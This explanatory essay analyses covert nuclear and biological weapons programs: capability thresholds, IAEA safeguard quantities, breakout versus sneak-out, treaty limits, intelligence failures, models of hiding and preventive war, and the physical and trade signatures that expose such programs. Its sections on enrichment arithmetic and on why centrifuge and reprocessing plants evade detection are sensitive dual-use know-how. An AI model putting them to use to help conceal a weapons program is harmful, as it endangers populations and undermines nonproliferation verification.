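# Covert weapons programs and the failure to detect them before a dangerous threshold

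## Hidden weapons programs and the thresholds they approach

In a covert weapons program, a state conceals the existence or purpose of an organized effort to build a weapon or some other dangerous capability. Since 1945, several states have made substantial progress toward nuclear or biological weapons before outsiders understood how far they had come. In other cases, outsiders believed a program had advanced when it had not. Both are errors in judging how far a program is from the point at which it becomes dangerous.

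Instruments can directly measure the buildup of some hazards, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026), from the US atmospheric agency NOAA, C. David Keeling began the record at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii in March 1958, and NOAA has run its own measurements in parallel since May 1974. The level reached 432.00 parts per million in May 2026, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026), and NOAA's separate average for the month was 432.3. Scientists agree on the level because the gas does not respond to being measured, though they disagree about what level would set off irreversible changes.

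A government building a secret weapon responds to efforts to detect it. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) separates uncertainty that comes from chance from uncertainty that comes from "an adverse interested party". *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example of the second kind. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, so he carries out the middle one. Even if the experts ranked the attacks competently, their ranking is wrong because the attacker used it to choose his target.

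Weapons programs raise the same difficulty. A government that learns which buildings or purchases its rivals watch will disguise those first. After that, a lack of evidence may mean either that nothing is happening or that the disguise works. This is nearly the reverse of the carbon dioxide problem, because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb takes, but outsiders do not know how much the government has.

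### Several thresholds in one program

A capability threshold is the point at which a program gains a dangerous new ability. A nuclear program has at least four: acquiring enough material for one bomb, building a working device, proving the device in a test, and producing a weapon that a missile or aircraft can deliver.

The hardest part of building a bomb is usually getting fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful form. Enrichment raises that share to about 5 percent or less for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, and the state must then separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes require specialized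 plants, which outsiders can look for.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear work, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which one cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to at least 20 percent. A significant quantity allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

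The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn its nuclear material into finished metal parts: seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from compounds of these metals, one to three months from material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These times are close to a worst case because they assume that the state has already built the plants, tested the process and prepared the rest of the device. This makes them suitable for deciding how often inspectors should visit.

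Experts disagree about how much outsiders can infer from a country's fissile material alone. In November 1993, US intelligence agencies judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons, because it had probably accumulated enough plutonium. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress, without that qualification, that North Korea had one and possibly two. North Korea then tested a device in 2006, with a yield probably below one kiloton. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) concludes that North Korea was still a non-nuclear state at that date and that US policy had rested on a gross overestimate. That goes a little far, since a device that fizzles can still kill a great many people, and North Korea's later tests were much larger. Still, the 2006 test came thirteen years after the first estimate, and it mostly failed.

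Hymans would keep the test as the main dividing line. A test is usually public and hard to dispute. But a state can have a bomb without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design; the explosion in New Mexico three weeks earlier was of a plutonium device. A test also comes too late to give early warning. Analysts who count material will credit some states with bombs they cannot yet build, but for early warning that error is probably better than missing a bomb until it is tested.

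A successful test does not complete an arsenal either. By Hymans's account, India still had at least a year of work left after its 1998 tests before it could claim a force that it could assemble in an emergency. The steps can also come out of order. South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start producing a stock of weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s.

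Both of those histories come from Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026). They use "nuclear threshold" more narrowly, for a zone just short of possession. A state in this zone could acquire at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They place the zone on a scale with times they describe as rough estimates.

| Stage | What the state has | Time to a usable weapon |
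|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, no weapons plan | More than 2 years |
| Hedging | A deliberate option that it can still reverse | More than 6 months |
| Nuclear threshold | Programs for material, basic weapon design and delivery | 3 to 6 months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components and an improvised means of delivery | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart | Hours to days |
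| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

Placing a real country on this scale is hard. Levite and Dalton list five things a threshold state has to develop: fissile material, a weapon design, a means of delivery, military forces and procedures to handle the weapon, and a political strategy. Observers mostly measure fissile material, because it is the easiest to count. It is also the only one of the five that an international body has a mandate to check.

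A state's own leaders may also be wrong about how far their program has advanced. Iraqi nuclear scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein a pace that was technically impossible. A foreign intelligence service that obtained such a promise would have had a genuine secret document with a false date in it. Foreign experts can also misjudge another country's program because they tend to compare it with how their own country built its bombs decades ago.

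### Breakout and sneak-out

A state that has decided to build a bomb can attempt a breakout or a sneak-out. In a breakout, it uses sites that inspectors already know about, stops cooperating or starts diverting material, and tries to finish before anyone can stop it. A sneak-out is slower, because the state builds a parallel program at secret sites.

Public debate has often centered on breakout, partly because analysts can estimate how many weeks a country would need to produce one significant quantity from a given stock of uranium and number of centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich it). Past cases, however, point toward sneak-out. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had secretly carried out nuclear activities that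 they were obliged to report, and none had openly tried to seize declared material under inspection. The sample is small and leaves out countries that were never caught, but those countries would most likely have worked in secret too, so the omission if anything strengthens Acton's point.

Inspectors are good at watching what a state has declared. In *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, a paper for the Washington Institute, Eisenstadt (2015) expected outsiders to discover a breakout attempt almost immediately at declared facilities, but late or perhaps never at undeclared ones. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) excludes open breakout from its analysis of undeclared weapons because open diversion would itself provide the warning that monitoring is meant to provide.

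Some sites are declared but, for purposes of detection, might as well be secret. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan but has not let inspectors in. In a confidential report of November 13, 2026, the agency called itself "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

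### What the treaties forbid

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 is one of two treaties that make most such programs unlawful. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Article I bars these states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping anyone else get them. Article II bars all other members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and from seeking help in making them. Article III requires these non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in peaceful use.

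The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so a member may build much of what a bomb program needs if it reports the material and does not intend to make a weapon. Article X also lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. By the IAEA's conversion times, a state with separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium and everything else prepared could finish a weapon's metal components well within those three months. India never signed the NPT, so its nuclear tests did not violate it.

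The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, took effect on March 26, 1975, and now has 189 parties. Article I, as reprinted by the National Academies, commits them never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents in war.

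Whether a laboratory may lawfully hold a dangerous microbe depends on its purpose, so a microbe held legally for vaccine work becomes unlawful if the aim changes to making a weapon. No amount of a microbe can serve as a threshold like the 25 kg of uranium-235, because a small live sample can grow into a large one. The convention also created no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or request an investigation by the UN Security Council, according to the summary of articles in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*.

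### Sources, errors and warning

Governments gather their own intelligence whether or not inspectors are present, and American monitoring of India used most kinds of it. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) publishes forty documents from that monitoring, dated 1958 to 1998. The CIA's Clandestine Service, which runs human sources, reported in October 1964 that India could develop a bomb but that its government did not plan to. A satellite photographed the reactor and plutonium plant at Trombay in February 1966. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, described two Indian atomic projects in 1972. Some information came from open sources, such as an Indian press release about the new plutonium plant that the American consulate in Bombay forwarded in 1964.

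*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also describes monitoring procurement, meaning the trade in equipment and materials that a program has to buy, and collecting physical evidence. An international network of about 300 stations detects waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests, and inspectors can take samples on site and look for traces of nuclear material.

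Even with all these sources, analysts can make two kinds of error. They can miss a real program, judging it absent or less advanced than it is, or raise a false alarm about a program that does not exist. Many misses are partial. According to Eisenstadt, US intelligence has a strong record of detecting that secret nuclear programs existed, but a much weaker record of working out how advanced they were, which route to a bomb they had taken and where the main sites were. With the same evidence, analysts can reduce misses only by requiring less proof before they raise an alarm, which increases false alarms.

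Davis (2003), a CIA veteran writing for the agency's Sherman Kent Center, observed that officials remember false alarms and hesitate over the next warning. Davis also distinguished strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is notice that a danger has grown or changed in character, given well before there are signs of a particular event. Tactical warning identifies who is involved in a particular event, and where and when it will happen. For a weapons program, strategic warning means that a state can or may cross a threshold, and tactical warning means that it is about to. American analysts had been assessing India's capacity to build a bomb since 1958, but gave no warning of its tests in 1974 or 1998.

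Three programs that outsiders missed or misread differed in what the state hid:

- **Iraq, until 1991:** a production route. Iraq worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones.
- **Soviet Union, early 1970s to early 1990s:** an organization's purpose. Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology enterprise, developed biological weapons.
- **India, May 1998:** the timing of the last step. Foreign governments knew that India could build a bomb, and India concealed its preparations to test one.

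## Why a state hides its progress

A state with a finished nuclear weapon is much more dangerous to attack. Until the weapon is finished, the state lacks that protection, and its rivals have a reason to attack or impose sanctions while they still can. That reason grows stronger as the program advances and rivals run out of time, then mostly disappears once the weapon exists, so the state is in the greatest danger just before the threshold.

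The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe looked for this pattern in 219 peacetime cases in which outsiders had estimated how far a program was from a bomb. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a preventive attack followed in about 6 percent of cases where the estimate was under four years, and in 1.9 percent where it was longer. Those rates imply no more than about thirteen attacks in total, so this comparison is shaky. The difference was much larger for planning, as governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb looked near.

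These figures concern a program's estimated progress, which may differ from its true progress. A state that looks six years from a bomb is safer than one that looks two years away, even if both are equally close. A state therefore has reason to hide its progress even when rivals already know the program exists.

Accepting inspections does not guarantee safety from attack either. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes, and many of the targeted programs were under IAEA safeguards. Iraq moved its bomb work to undeclared sites after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

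### Four ways to pursue a bomb

Narang (2022), in *Seeking the bomb*, sorts states by how they pursued nuclear weapons. Sprinters build openly and as fast as they can. Hedgers assemble the technical means but stop short of a weapon. Sheltered pursuers build while a great power tolerates the program because it finds them useful for other purposes. Hiders try to finish a weapon before anyone discovers the program.

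Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, describes when a state chooses each strategy. A state hedges if it faces no acute threat, if a great power has formally guaranteed its security, or if its politicians do not agree on wanting a bomb. A state with a threat, no guarantee and a domestic consensus pursues one. It sprints if it is too strong for others to stop. A vulnerable state needs a great power to shelter it, and hides its program if it has none.

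| Strategy | States that used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | All six got the bomb |
| Hedging | Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil | None got the bomb |
| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three got the bomb |
| Hiding | Ten states, including Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and South Africa | Only South Africa got the bomb |

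Some states fit more than one row because a state can change its strategy over the decades. India, for example, is a sprinter in one list of Narang's cases and a hedger in another.

At least 29 states have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book, counts ten hiders. Together, these counts imply that all nine states that tried and failed were hiders.

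These outcomes are weaker evidence against hiding than they look, because states do not choose their strategies at random. They hide because others could stop them if they worked openly, and Libya or Syria would probably have done even worse by sprinting. The perfect record of sheltered pursuit is also a little misleading. Historians can tell that a great power tolerated a program partly because that power never stopped it, so sheltered programs succeed partly by definition. The ten known hiders also leave out any state that started a secret program and gave it up before anyone noticed.

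Narang reports that the theory correctly predicts more than 85 percent of the historical cases. Switzer considers it a useful rule of thumb rather than a testable model. One objection is that the theory is circular, since it starts with states that want a bomb because of their enemies, and the question is then whether they face a threat. Switzer also doubts that a signed security treaty matters as much as whether the state believes its protector will honor it. Monteiro and Debs, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, avoid this problem by asking whether any ally offers *reliable* protection, although that is harder to observe than a treaty.

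Regardless of these details, the theory's main prediction for detection is that most states that seek a bomb in future will have to hide their programs unless they find a protector, because the major powers that could sprint already have nuclear weapons.

### When hiding is the better bet

A small model shows how a vulnerable state might compare hiding with sprinting. Its numbers are only an illustration and describe no real program.

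Suppose a secret program needs T years of work and runs a constant yearly risk of exposure, λ, and suppose exposure always ends it. The chance that it produces a bomb is then e^(−λT). With λ = 0.1 and T = 10, this is about 37 percent. (Strictly, λ is a continuous rate. A flat 10 percent chance at the end of each year would give 35 percent.)

A state that sprints succeeds with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance that others stop it. Hiding is the better choice when p is above about 0.63. Sprinting works 20 percent of the time at p = 0.8, so the state should hide, but it works half the time at p = 0.5, which makes it the better choice there.

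However, secrecy usually slows the work. A hidden program may have to buy equipment through intermediaries, build smaller plants or stop work during inspections.

| Yearly exposure risk (λ) | Years of work (T) | Chance that a hider finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 15 | 22% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 37% |

If secrecy stretches the work from ten years to fifteen without lowering the yearly risk of detection, hiding is only slightly more likely to succeed than a sprint with a 20 percent chance. Beyond about sixteen years, the sprint is more likely to succeed. The chance of staying hidden depends only on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years (λT), so a precaution that halves the yearly risk and doubles the time gains nothing.

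Narang's count of one success in ten attempts implies a λT of about 2.3, or λ = 0.23 per year over ten years. The comparison is rough, since not every hider stopped because of exposure, but it suggests that λ = 0.1 understates the risk of exposure.

The model's least realistic assumption is that exposure ends the program. North Korea continued for years after American intelligence knew of its work. If half of the exposed programs still finished, the 37 percent in the first row would rise to about 68 percent. The model also holds the yearly risk of detection constant, although a large plant near completion is probably easier to spot than a few scientists with a plan. It leaves out the consequences of failure as well. Narang told MIT that such leaders often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime", which would make a low chance of success easier to accept.

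### Models of preventive war

Other governments make no decisions in that illustration. Political scientists have built more elaborate models in which a rival watches the program and chooses whether to attack.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) note that a state must spend money on a weapons program before it gains any benefit, which gives a rival time to attack. In their model, the result is always peace if the rival can see every such investment. The rival would go to war to prevent a weapon that would greatly shift the balance of power, so its threat is credible and the state does not start building. If the rival might miss the investment, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

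The model predicts that war is more likely when the rival's information is poor, and when the weapon would shift power a lot relative to the losses expected from a war. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) uses this to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and did not attack North Korea, which actually had a nuclear program. American leaders expected small losses in a war against Iraq and thought an Iraqi bomb would shift power considerably. A North Korean bomb would change less, because North Korea could already do enormous damage with conventional weapons, which limited what the United States could do.

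The comparison with North Korea is convincing, but the model fits the timing of the Iraq war less well. Saddam Hussein let UN inspectors return in late 2002 after an absence of nearly four years, so American information was, if anything, improving in the months before the invasion. William Spaniel, another political scientist, objected that imperfect information cannot explain the war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before it began. David Lake, whose account Debs and Monteiro were answering, put more weight on bias and self-delusion, and argued that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programs. Debs and Monteiro concede that their framework cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much, even though their explanation of the war depends heavily on that judgment.

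*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear program that moves through an early stage and a late stage, where each step forward depends partly on luck. A rival state sometimes learns which stage the program has reached and sometimes learns nothing. The rival tolerates an early program and attacks if it discovers a late one, provided that a bomb would harm it more than a war would.

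In this model, the rival grows more suspicious the longer it hears nothing. Suppose an early-stage program has a 10 percent chance each year of reaching the late stage, and a late-stage program has a 20 percent chance each year of producing a weapon. If the rival has just confirmed that the program is in its early stage, then by Bas and Coe's formula it should put the chance that the program is in its late stage at 8 percent after one year without news, 26 percent after five, and 36 percent after ten. The chance levels off at 44 percent, because a program that had been in the late stage for long would probably have produced a weapon by then. With other rates, it can climb toward certainty. In either case, the rival may eventually attack because it has heard nothing.

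A late-stage program is in a race with the rival's intelligence service. If it finishes in a given period with probability s, and the rival otherwise detects it with probability d, its chance of finishing first is

s / (s + d − sd).

With s = 0.2 and d = 0.3, the formula gives 45 percent. Bas and Coe treat it as an upper limit on the builder's chances, because the rival might also attack during a silence.

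In this model, surprise bombs, repeated crises and mistaken wars can all happen even when everyone acts rationally. Better intelligence can even help the state building the weapon, because a rival that confirms the program is in its early stage may relax, and the program may then advance before the rival looks again.

The model fits some of the best-known cases badly. Without a deal, its builder always invests, so the rival can be wrong about how far the program has advanced but not about whether it exists. That doesn't fit Iraq in 2003, which had no active program. The model also assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon immediately, but South Africa built its bombs in the 1980s and didn't announce them until 1993. Finally, any report the rival receives about the program's stage is true, whereas real intelligence services also have to deal with false reports.

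Accurate intelligence may not prevent a mistaken attack either. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) models a rival that knows neither whether a state has a bomb nor whether the state wants to deter an attack or provoke one to win support. With some probability, the state builds no bomb, the rival's intelligence correctly finds none, the state refuses inspections, and the rival attacks anyway. The rival knows its intelligence can be wrong, so a correct negative finding is not enough to reassure it.

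### Openness that exposes targets

Even a state with no bomb may have reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that openness can be dangerous, because inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. To work, an arms control agreement has to reveal enough to show that the state is complying, but not so much that its rival would rather use the information against it.

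In their model, τ is the chance that monitoring catches secret work in a given period. Apart from a discount for delay, the state will not cheat secretly if

[s + τ(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where s is the chance that the work produces a weapon in that period, G is what the state gains by having the weapon rather than facing punishment, and c is the cost of the work. On the left side, R is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. The state loses that reward if its work succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if monitoring catches the work before it succeeds. τ has to be high when cheating is tempting.

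A state can safely accept only so much monitoring. If preventing cheating requires more than that, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing useful for an attack, some agreement would always be possible, even with a state strongly tempted to cheat.

Iraq after 1991 was close to the worst case, because inspecting for weapons also meant exposing Saddam's personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programs and guarding Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to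 inspectors would threaten the regime's internal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces for a different reason. They would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped trusting British promises of protection. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore some evidence of a secret program, but fairly weak evidence when the state has other secrets in the same places.

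Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem by narrowing inspections. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed inspecting just one production facility, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments knew some violations might go undetected, but they considered the risk acceptable and signed the INF Treaty.

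That solution suited missiles leaving a known factory. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be milder for a ban on producing fissile material than for a ban on turning the material into weapons. Producing it takes large, slow and distinctive plants. Weapons work is smaller and quicker, and a state can pass it off as conventional explosives testing at any of its many military bases.

### Why a builder eventually has to reveal something

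One of the main reasons to have a weapon is to deter attack, and a state can do that only if its rivals know, or at least suspect, what it has. Surprise can make a state's own attack more effective, as Austin Long noted in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, but keeping the weapon secret undermines deterrence. The safest plan for a vulnerable state is usually to hide the program until the weapon is ready and then reveal it.

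Some states gain more by revealing an unfinished capability than by hiding it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among those that used their potential to make a bomb as a way to deter threats or gain influence. Coe (2012) suggested, in a chapter of *Economic Origins of War and Peace* written with Bas, that some states invest in a program as much to get a better deal for giving it up as to get the bomb. In a later article, Bas and Coe found that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when rivals believe it is nearly finished. The late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one may turn down an early offer and keep building, even though looking close to a bomb invites attack.

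Saddam may have wanted some of this benefit without a program. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that he had kept his capabilities ambiguous to impress Iran, Israel and opponents at home. Coe and Vaynman disagree and think he resisted inspections mainly to protect himself. The recordings and the choice of sites support their view, though Saddam could have had both motives. Neither motive fully explains why he risked an invasion that his army could not stop. He may have expected a response more like the one in 1998, when the United States answered a dispute over inspections with a few days of air strikes and left him in power.

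## The physical and commercial traces a program leaves

The yearly risk that outsiders will expose a hidden program depends partly on its signatures, the observable traces of its work. Reactors give off heat, reprocessing plants release radioactive gas, and nuclear tests shake the ground. Programs also leave traces when they hire people and buy equipment. Seismic waves from a large test cross the whole planet, while the magnetic field around a small enrichment plant fades within a few kilometers, so the risk of exposure depends heavily on which technology a state chooses.

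### Electricity, heat and building size

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a description of the plant by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT. The plant covered 44 acres, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would have fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

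Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp give the standard formula in Physics Today (2008):

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, requires 27.8 kg of product at 90 percent enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the waste, or "tails", contains 0.3 percent, the plant takes in about 6,060 kg of natural uranium and discards all but the product. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed, so the total is about 5,400 units.

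Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, according to *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001). Producing 5,400 units over a year would need an average of 1.5 megawatts. Bernstein estimates that centrifuges need about a tenth as much power, or 150 kilowatts. An older type of centrifuge would need about 216 kilowatts, based on figures in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007).

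Even 1.5 megawatts is an ordinary load for a factory. Diffusion plants were conspicuous mainly because they are hard to build small. One diffusion stage separates the isotopes by a factor of at most 1.004, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge, so the uranium has to pass through far more stages.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Average power for one significant quantity a year | 1.5 megawatts | 0.15 to 0.22 megawatts |
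| Stages needed to reach weapons grade | About 4,000 (Portsmouth, Ohio) | 30 to 40 |
| Floor area | 70,000 m² (Lanzhou, China, the smallest diffusion plant) | 500 m² (estimate for 1,000 machines) |

The areas in the table differ by a factor of 140, but the plants do not have equal output. For plants of equal output, Bernstein puts the ratio of roof areas at about ten to one. The larger ratio is still the relevant one for a state that wants only a bomb or two a year, because the state has to hide the whole building.

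Bernstein tested whether commercial satellite images could show that a diffusion plant was running, using thermal images of Portsmouth from 1991 and 1994. The three process buildings, each larger than 11 hectares, stood out in both. Heat from inside typically makes such a roof 10 to 15°C warmer than the outside air, but a steady 15-mile-per-hour wind could lower the measured roof temperature by about as much. Bernstein concluded that thermal images could prompt an inspection but were not reliable enough on their own, because weather and deliberate concealment could both defeat them.

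A centrifuge plant is much harder to spot. One thermal pixel from Landsat-7, the newer of the satellites Bernstein considered, covers 3,600 square meters, and a 500-square-meter plant would fill about a seventh of it. Sharper sensors would be of limited help because the building is barely warm. Wood, Glaser and Kemp put a typical centrifuge plant at 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for diffusion. Ordinary satellite photographs can show the layout of a known plant, as they do at Kahuta in Pakistan, but analysts first need some idea of where to look. Power lines and substations can help them find a site when its process needs a lot of electricity, as Iraq's did at Tarmiya.

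Habib considered whether the magnetic field from the centrifuges' electric motors might reveal a plant. A detector would pick up the field at 0.5 to 3 kilometers at best. Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, a detector ten times as sensitive would have only about double the range.

Plutonium is easier to detect at the production stage, because infrared satellites can search for a reactor's waste heat leaving buildings or entering rivers and the sea, as Kemp explained in MIT News' *Explained*. A state can hide that heat, but not easily. Kemp considers the remaining work nearly impossible to detect once a state has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because a small team could assemble a device in an office building.

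### Gases and dust

Toward the end of the Second World War, American aircraft collected air over Germany to look for radioactive xenon, a sign of a working reactor. The most useful gas for detecting plutonium separation is krypton-85, which escapes when a reprocessing plant breaks down used reactor fuel. It does not react with other substances and is hard to capture.

According to *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018), two or three air-sampling stations downwind could confirm that a known reprocessing plant, such as the one at Yongbyon in North Korea, had shut down. Finding a plant at an unknown location within 10 million square kilometers, roughly the area of China or the United States, would take about 50 air samples a day from random places for 90 percent certainty. If the plant separated only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, 50 daily samples would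 find it only about half the time, and reaching 90 percent would take about 150.

The main obstacle to finding secret reprocessing plants by the krypton-85 they release is the krypton-85 already in the air after seven decades of reprocessing, much of it for lawful civilian purposes. Its half-life is 10.8 years, so if civilian reprocessing ended, the background would fall over the following decades and secret plants would become easier to find. Satellites might spot the thick shielding walls of a new reprocessing plant during construction, but they would probably miss a plant inside an existing industrial building.

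Enrichment plants release even less. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Kemp (2008) wrote in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* that there was no publicly known way to identify such a plant from more than a few kilometers away. He suggested looking instead for the plant that supplies its uranium gas. When that gas escapes, it reacts with moisture to form uranyl fluoride, a dust that does not occur naturally. Measuring uranium in the air would not work, because soil dust contains it too.

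Kemp modeled a supply plant large enough to support one bomb a year. He assumed it would leak at the same proportional rate as an American plant of the 1960s, or about 10 grams of gas a day. Using weather records from Texas, he estimated that 200 to 300 kilometers from the plant, the uranyl fluoride would make up about one part per billion of the dust in city air. Some laboratory methods are that sensitive, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work on such a mixed sample. His estimate also depends heavily on the leak rate. He had data from only one old plant, and a modern one with good filters would presumably release much less.

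Eight years later there was still no working system. In the abstract of *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), Kemp attributes this to cost, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the signals and the ease of simple countermeasures. He expected that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods. But he later proposed scattering cheap solar-powered sensors around a country and using weather data to trace any uranyl fluoride to an area of a few city blocks. Inspectors could then ask to enter the buildings there and wipe surfaces for particles, which is far more sensitive than sampling distant air.

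Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) point out in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that inspectors will struggle to show that a country has no secret plants because the signals are so weak.

### Purchases and people

Equipment orders can leave evidence of a program thousands of kilometers from its buildings. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade, financial and shipping records for illicit purchases. A state can try to avoid detection by ordering through front companies, buying goods that also have civilian uses, or making the equipment itself.

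Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a simple 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Fourteen countries had managed it with very modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). If Kemp is right, monitoring imports will miss a patient state that builds everything at home.

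Most states that worked in secret have sought foreign help instead of taking the time to develop the technology alone. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987 through the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which also supplied Libya. Iraq's centrifuge work made little progress until German engineers helped. Purchases have therefore been a better clue than Kemp's argument suggests, but not a dependable one, since Iran's program ran for more than 15 years before it became public.

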